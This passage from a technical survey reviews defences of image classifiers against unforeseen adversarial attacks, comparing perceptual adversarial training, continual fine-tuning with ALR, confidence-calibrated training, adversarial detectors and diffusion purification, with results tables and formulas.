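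To check the measure, they collected about 14,000 judgements from online workers, who saw an image and an attacked copy for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Averaged by attack and budget, the AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. People called identical pairs different 4.1% of the time.

The table compares PAT with other training methods on ResNet-50s. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the union also includes a JPEG attack. The union doesn't include LPA.

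| Data set | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max, all four types | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
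| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

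These results are strong for a method that trains on none of the four or five attacks in the union. On CIFAR-10, PAT matches or beats max training on all four types and takes a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, the AlexNet version is as accurate as ℓ2 training on clean images and ℓ2 attacks, and its union accuracy is twice as high. PAT's main drawback is lower accuracy against the norm attacks on CIFAR-10, where it is about 20 points behind ℓ∞ training on ℓ∞ attacks.

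Dai and colleagues object that these attacks are not unforeseen by their definition, because the LPIPS limit already allows much of what the other attacks can do. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support this, since LPA fooled their network on nearly every ImageNet-100 image that ℓ2 or StAdv attacks did. If so, PAT's advantage is mainly that it trains on a better choice of perturbation.

That doesn't make its robustness a formality. If the other permitted sets lay inside the source, the source accuracy would guarantee the rest, but PAT's accuracy under LPA is only 2.4% on ImageNet-100. A guarantee at that level says almost nothing about the 45% it scores under ℓ∞ attack. The low figure also means that anyone who has PAT's own threat model can defeat the network almost every time. (The *MultiRobustBench* tests by Dai and colleagues count a network as robust to LPIPS attacks only if it withstands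 LPA and a second attack based on PGD.)

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) points out that PAT relies on LPIPS without establishing that LPIPS withstands imperceptible changes, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that adversarial examples exist for LPIPS. If an invisible change can produce a large LPIPS distance, PAT's training set leaves out some of the attacks it should contain. *R-LPIPS* trains the measure's channel weights on attacked images but keeps the underlying AlexNet unchanged. It proposes using the new measure in PAT but leaves the experiment to future work, and it offers no guarantee that the measure is safe.

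Dai and colleagues combined PAT with variation regularisation on CIFAR-10. With the AlexNet distance and a training limit of 0.5, union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy under LPA rose from 2.2% to 29.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, to 85.1%, but accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about 7 points. Those two attacks were the only tests in this comparison with a gradient-free component. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern, and their check for it covered only networks trained on norm attacks. At a training limit of 1, the regulariser tripled accuracy under LPA, to 30.8%, but raised union accuracy by one point.

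### Adding new attacks by fine-tuning

Developers can also update a network after they learn of a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, begin with adversarial training on one attack and fine-tune the network whenever another appears. They set a loose limit on the loss while developers respond to each new attack and a stricter one afterward. The first training run must therefore give some robustness to undiscovered attacks, and each update must preserve robustness to earlier ones.

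Their theorem compares any two attacks, with permitted sets C₁ and C₂, and neither set has to contain the other:

$$L_1-L_2 \le M\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

Here h gives the class scores, M bounds how fast the loss changes as those scores change, and D is a sampling error. Developers can reduce only the first term before they know the second attack. Success also depends on the second term falling, as with the variation bound.

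The regulariser, ALR, is the term for the known attack:

$$R_{\text{ALR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

ALR measures how far an attack can move the scores from those of the clean image, while variation measures how far apart the scores of two attacked images can be. The variation is always between one and two times the ALR value. ALR searches for only one attacked image, and Dai and colleagues use a single gradient step to find it.

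The table gives results for a wide CIFAR-10 network over a sequence of four attacks. Each update lasts ten epochs. Each batch uses one known attack, and attacks with high recent error are used more often. The union covers all four attacks at every stage.

| Stage | ALR | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 | No | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
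| Trained on ℓ2 | Yes | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| StAdv added | No | 84.7% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 13.8% |
| StAdv added | Yes | 86.0% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| ℓ∞ added | No | 85.1% | 67.3% | 48.1% | 33.4% | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| ℓ∞ added | Yes | 86.6% | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| ReColorAdv added | No | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
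| ReColorAdv added | Yes | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

ALR made the biggest difference before any update. The regularised network had been trained only on ℓ2 attacks, yet its union accuracy was 31.3%, less than 4 points below its final level. The first update halved that accuracy, because training on StAdv made the network more robust to that attack but much less robust to ℓ∞ attacks, which weren't yet on the developers' list.

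ALR also reduces forgetting. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on StAdv alone, without replaying ℓ2 attacks, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 24 points without ALR and by 8 points with it.

The StAdv and ReColorAdv figures may be too high, because these attacks ran for only 20 steps. In the 2022 experiments with variation regularisation, increasing ReColorAdv from 10 to 100 steps lowered one network's accuracy by 47 points.

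Training a new network on all four attacks with the max strategy gave a union accuracy of 37.4% but took 61 hours. The whole regularised sequence took 27 hours, including 17 for the initial training and about three for each update. Retraining with a randomly chosen attack for each batch took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. Fine-tuning is therefore the fastest response to a single new attack, but retraining with random attacks can be faster when all the attacks are known in advance.

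ALR helped less on other data sets. On ImageNette, it narrowed the gap to training from scratch but didn't close it, and on CIFAR-100 it generally gave no improvement over plain fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues don't claim that training can prepare a network for everything. They reject the option of training once for unforeseen attacks and never updating, because such methods don't achieve high robustness across many attacks. Their own tests of initial training support this. They trained networks on a single norm attack and tested them on 12 attacks, the four above and the eight from ImageNet-UA:

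| Regulariser | Trained on ℓ2: average | Union | Trained on ℓ∞: average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 0.1% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| Variation | 48.9% | 5.4% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| ALR | 48.9% | 5.9% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Uniform random noise | 49.2% | 6.2% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

No network reached a union accuracy of 10%. Random noise, which needs no search, did as well as the optimised regularisers on unseen attacks, but it lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks from 51.0% to 40.6%. Noise during fine-tuning also reduced union accuracy for many pairs of attacks.

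Updating also assumes that developers find out about a new attack and can reproduce it. That is realistic when researchers publish the method, but an attacker may keep it secret, and Dai and colleagues leave the monitoring needed to detect such attacks to future work. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which developers have only a few examples of each new attack. Forgetting is also still a problem according to *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025), which attributes it to methods that keep adjusting one shared set of weights. The paper proposes separate defence experts, with routers that choose and combine them for each input.

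## Defences that reject or clean inputs

All the methods so far try to make a network label attacked images correctly. A system can also decline to answer when an input looks suspicious, or clean the image before classifying it. In experiments, both approaches still depend on choices about the attack, though they might seem to avoid the need for a fixed budget because neither requires the network to learn the right answer for every possible change.

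### Training a network to lose confidence

Adversarial training pushes a network towards a confident, correct answer everywhere in the ℓ∞ box, but requires nothing outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that a network cannot sensibly extend high confidence past the box, because the correct label stops applying at some distance from the image. Low confidence can safely extend in any direction, so their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. The trained system then rejects inputs on which the network's confidence is too low. Variation regularisation, by contrast, tries to keep the answer correct under larger perturbations.

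For an attacked image x + δ with true label y, the training target is

$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here K is the number of classes, and onehot(y) gives the correct class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so the target probability of the correct class falls steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 100% for the clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, 15% at a quarter, and about 10% at half, roughly the same as for every other class.

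Half of each training batch is clean, so the network still learns to be confident on ordinary images. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack maximises the network's confidence in any wrong class, because an input that only lowered the network's confidence would be rejected.

A two-point example shows why this can help clean accuracy. Suppose the inputs 0 and ε have different labels, and 0 occurs 30% of the time. Adversarial training uses both labels at both points, so the best resulting classifier always predicts the more common label and is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT trains the classifier to split its prediction evenly between the labels on attacked inputs. This doesn't outweigh the clean training, so the best classifier makes no errors.

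### Counting errors when a system can refuse

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold τ using clean images alone, so that the system rejects at most 1% of those it would classify correctly. They then define the robust error as

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}(\tau)}{N_{\text{accepted}}(\tau)}$$

The numerator is the number of test images for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer that passes the threshold. The denominator is the number of test images with at least one permitted version whose answer, right or wrong, passes it. For example, if 95 of 100 images have such a version and the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted for 38 of them, the error is 40%. With a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary robust error.

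A rejected attack does not count as an error. If an attacker could make the system refuse every image but never accept a wrong answer, the robust error would be close to zero, although the system would be useless during the attack. Refusing images may be acceptable when a person can take over, but robust error measured this way is not comparable with that of networks that must always answer.

The table gives robust errors, so lower is better. For each image, Stutz and colleagues took the worst result from a large set of attacks, including several that use no gradients, and they applied the same 1% rejection rule to every network. The training budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) for the other two data sets. In the same order, the larger ℓ∞ budgets were 0.4 and 0.06, the ℓ2 budgets were 3 and 2, and the ℓ1 budgets were 18 and 24. In the last column, the attacker could change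 only 15 pixels on MNIST and 10 on the others.

| Data set | Training | Clean | ℓ∞, training budget | ℓ∞, larger | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.1% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.8% |
| SVHN | PGD | 4.6% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | CCAT | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
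| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

On MNIST, CCAT removes the sharp failure just past 0.3. On SVHN, it beats PGD training under every attack, including the one used in PGD training. On all three data sets, it also rejects every attack that starts from random noise instead of a real image, while PGD-trained networks accept at least 72% of them.

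The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. CCAT still has the lowest error of the three on the unseen norms, although attackers fool it on more than half the images under ℓ2 and ℓ1. At twice the ℓ∞ training budget, its error is 92.4%, slightly worse than PGD training. The argument that low confidence extends beyond the box assumes that the network has learned it inside the box, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker can find a confident wrong answer there for about two-thirds of the images. Network size may explain part of the gap to TRADES, whose network had roughly ten times as many weights.

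CCAT is also harder to test. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, while the worst case over 84 runs was 39.1%. For a network trained on half clean and half attacked images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this larger gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to break. But each run missed many errors that other runs found, so a better attack could well find more.

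### Detectors trained on one attack

A separate detector can also decide which inputs to reject. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to a middle layer of an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained this network to tell clean images from attacked ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Although the ℓ∞ changes were at most 4 grey levels, the detector was more than 90% accurate on every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

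Detectors trained at a small budget worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at a large budget did poorly at smaller ones. This is the reverse of adversarial training, where a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 also resists attacks at 4/255. A likely reason is that a detector sensitive to a faint pattern also responds to a stronger version, while one trained on strong patterns can miss faint ones.

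Detectors also transferred unevenly between attack algorithms. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on BIM caught FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did not reliably catch BIM. The next table gives detection accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. DeepFool finds small perturbations by repeatedly approximating the classifier as linear and stepping towards the nearest class boundary.

| Detector trained on | FGSM | BIM | ℓ2 version of BIM | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ |
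|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| ℓ2 version of BIM | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detector trained on FGSM does nearly as well on BIM here, but its accuracy falls to between 61% and 66% on the two ℓ2 attacks. Detectors trained on DeepFool transfer best, which again suggests that it is better to train on small perturbations. But training can fail when the perturbations are very small. A detector trained on ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 400 did no better than guessing on attacks at that budget, while one trained at 1,200 detected them with 78% accuracy.

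None of these attackers knew about the detector. Metzen and colleagues also tested one who did, using a version of BIM with the update

$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{(t)} + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{class}}) + \sigma\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{detect}})\big]\Big\}$$

The first gradient pushes the image towards a wrong label, the second pushes it towards being classed as clean by the detector, and σ sets the balance between them. With a budget of one grey level and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to 50%, while the classifier's was below 30%. Training the detector on this attack, with σ drawn at random, kept its accuracy above 70% for every σ tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) independently confirmed that the detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but a white-box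 attack then defeated it completely with changes too small to see.

### A detector with a secret

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare the features that the classifier computes for each image with a copy of the image whose pixel values are rounded to nearby prime numbers. For instance, on a scale of 0 to 100, a value of 38 becomes 37 or 41, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. An attack moves the features towards a wrong class but should affect the rounded copy much less. The detector measures this mismatch by comparing the image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours among the rounded copies, then passes six such measurements to a standard classifier.

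Kaul and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM and PGD examples and tested it on four other attacks. The last column below is calculated from the reported accuracy and recall, assuming half the test images were clean.

| Unseen attack | Accuracy | Attacked images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, an optimisation attack | 97.5% | 100% | 5% |
| Square Attack | 93.5% | 98% | 11% |
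| Rotation and shift | 95.5% | 99% | 8% |
| Patch | 95.0% | 100% | 10% |

The detector catches nearly all attacks, including two that no norm limit describes well, but its weakness is false alarms. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a detector that flags 8% of clean images raises about 80 false alarms for every actual attack. On Square Attack, the detector was also slightly less accurate than feature squeezing (93.5% against 94.5%), a much older method that compares the classifier's outputs before and after smoothing the image.

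How well a detector appears to perform can depend on the false-alarm rate it is allowed. In the main tests by Kaul and colleagues, an older detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 91.3% accurate on PGD examples for CIFAR-10 at a 15% false-alarm rate. Stutz and colleagues allowed it only 1% false alarms and kept the worst result from many attack runs on each image, and its robust error was 94.1%.

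In the transfer test, the attackers targeted only the classifier and took no account of the detector. A separate test used an attacker who knew the detector's design but not its secret bits. This attacker maximised

$$L(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big]$$

where C measures how far the attacked image x has moved from the original x₀ under both descriptions, averaged over guesses b for the secret bits. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grey images.

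This is encouraging, but the attack could be stronger. The penalty keeps the image's features close to those of the original, but the classifier computes its answer from those same features, so the two parts of the objective conflict. An attacker could instead aim for features typical of a clean image from the wrong class, or attack the detector's final score directly. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the second description provides little useful gradient for PGD unless the attacker replaces the rounding with a smoother function.

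The secret may not add much protection either. On a scale of 10,000 levels, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a secret bit alters a pixel by less than one grey level. The paper's proofs also rest on assumptions about how strongly the features respond to pixel changes, and they do not rule out attacks that affect both descriptions alike. Gaussian blur is one such attack, and it had the lowest detection rate in the main tests, 73%.

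### Purification with a diffusion model

A rejected image gets no answer. Purification tries to recover the original picture so that an ordinary classifier can label it. DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the possibly attacked image xₐ:

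$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

Here z is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise time t* goes from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise while preserving the object in the picture. Neither network is trained on attacked images.

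On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a reported clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training images. On unseen attacks, DiffPure scored higher than perceptual adversarial training: 70.0% versus 30.2% under ℓ∞, 70.9% versus 34.9% under ℓ2 at a budget of 1, and 55.0% versus 46.4% under StAdv.

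### The noise level as a hidden budget

DiffPure has no ε, but the developer has to choose t*. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as t* grows, so more noise hides more of the attack. It also hides more of the object. A second theorem limits the distance between the clean image and the purified one:

$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma(t^*)\,C_2$$

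where γ rises with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on it. This bound is smallest at t* = 0, when DiffPure does nothing. It therefore shows the cost of adding noise but cannot show that purification removes an attack.

Nie and colleagues used a different t* for each kind of test. The last column of the table is the typical noise per pixel value, calculated from the standard noise schedule and measured relative to the image's contrast.

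| Test | t* | Noise, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen attacks | 0.125 | 55 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.15 | 66 |

As the noise level t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Robust accuracy against StAdv peaked at t* = 0.15, a higher noise level than for either norm attack. Choosing t* is thus much like choosing a training budget, because a low value leaves strong attacks in place and a high one lowers clean accuracy. Lee and Kim (2023) add in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that developers have no proper way to tune such settings when training involves no attacks. Adjusting the noise level also does not help against some perturbation types. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes,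 because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

Noise of 43 grey levels does not hide an attack of 8, because the two add up differently across pixels, as they did for the linear classifier. An attack that moves every pixel value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, while the noise has a typical size of only 0.17 along that direction. The denoiser therefore has to remove the perturbation, and an attacker can search for perturbations that survive denoising. An ℓ2 attack of 0.5 is much easier to defend against, because it is only about three times the noise along its direction.

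### Re-evaluating purification with better gradients

That search needs the gradient through the whole purifier, and the memory needed to compute it grows with the number of denoising steps. Some developers avoided the problem with BPDA, which replaces the purifier with a simpler function when computing gradients. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient misleading.

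Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps so they could compute gradients directly through the shortened process. They averaged the gradients over 20 runs because the purifier's noise differs each time. They ran PGD for 200 steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) presents another attack built for diffusion purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes exact gradients through the full process, recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. GDMP is a similar diffusion purifier.

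| Re-evaluation | Defence | Claimed, or measured with older gradients | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | DiffPure | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | DiffPure | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | GDMP | 90.1% | 41.0% |

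The corrected figures differ by up to 17 points. A weak attack can only overstate robustness, so the lower figures are the better estimates if the purifiers had the same settings. On those figures, DiffPure scores about 18 points below the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat.

Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack, the standard benchmark attack, was weaker than PGD against DiffPure, a randomised defence. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients for such defences.

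Stronger attacks also weaken the evidence that randomness explains DiffPure's success. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy at 8/255 fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when the denoising steps added no fresh randomness, and they took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. *ADBM* (2024) made a similar comparison with a stronger attack. DiffPure scored 45.8% with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 100 steps and 41.2% with DDIM, a sampler that normally adds none. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness in the earlier test probably came from the difficulty of attacking a randomised defence.

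DiffPure kept 79.5% accuracy under Lee and Kim's ℓ2 attack at a budget of 0.5, about the same as the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues reported and the 78.3% of the best comparable network trained on ℓ2 attacks. This fits the calculation above, since the noise hides far more of an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 than of an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. The figures for unseen attacks are less reliable, because Nie and colleagues also measured them with the adjoint method. The 70.0% under ℓ∞ is probably much too high, and the 55.0% under StAdv may be as well.
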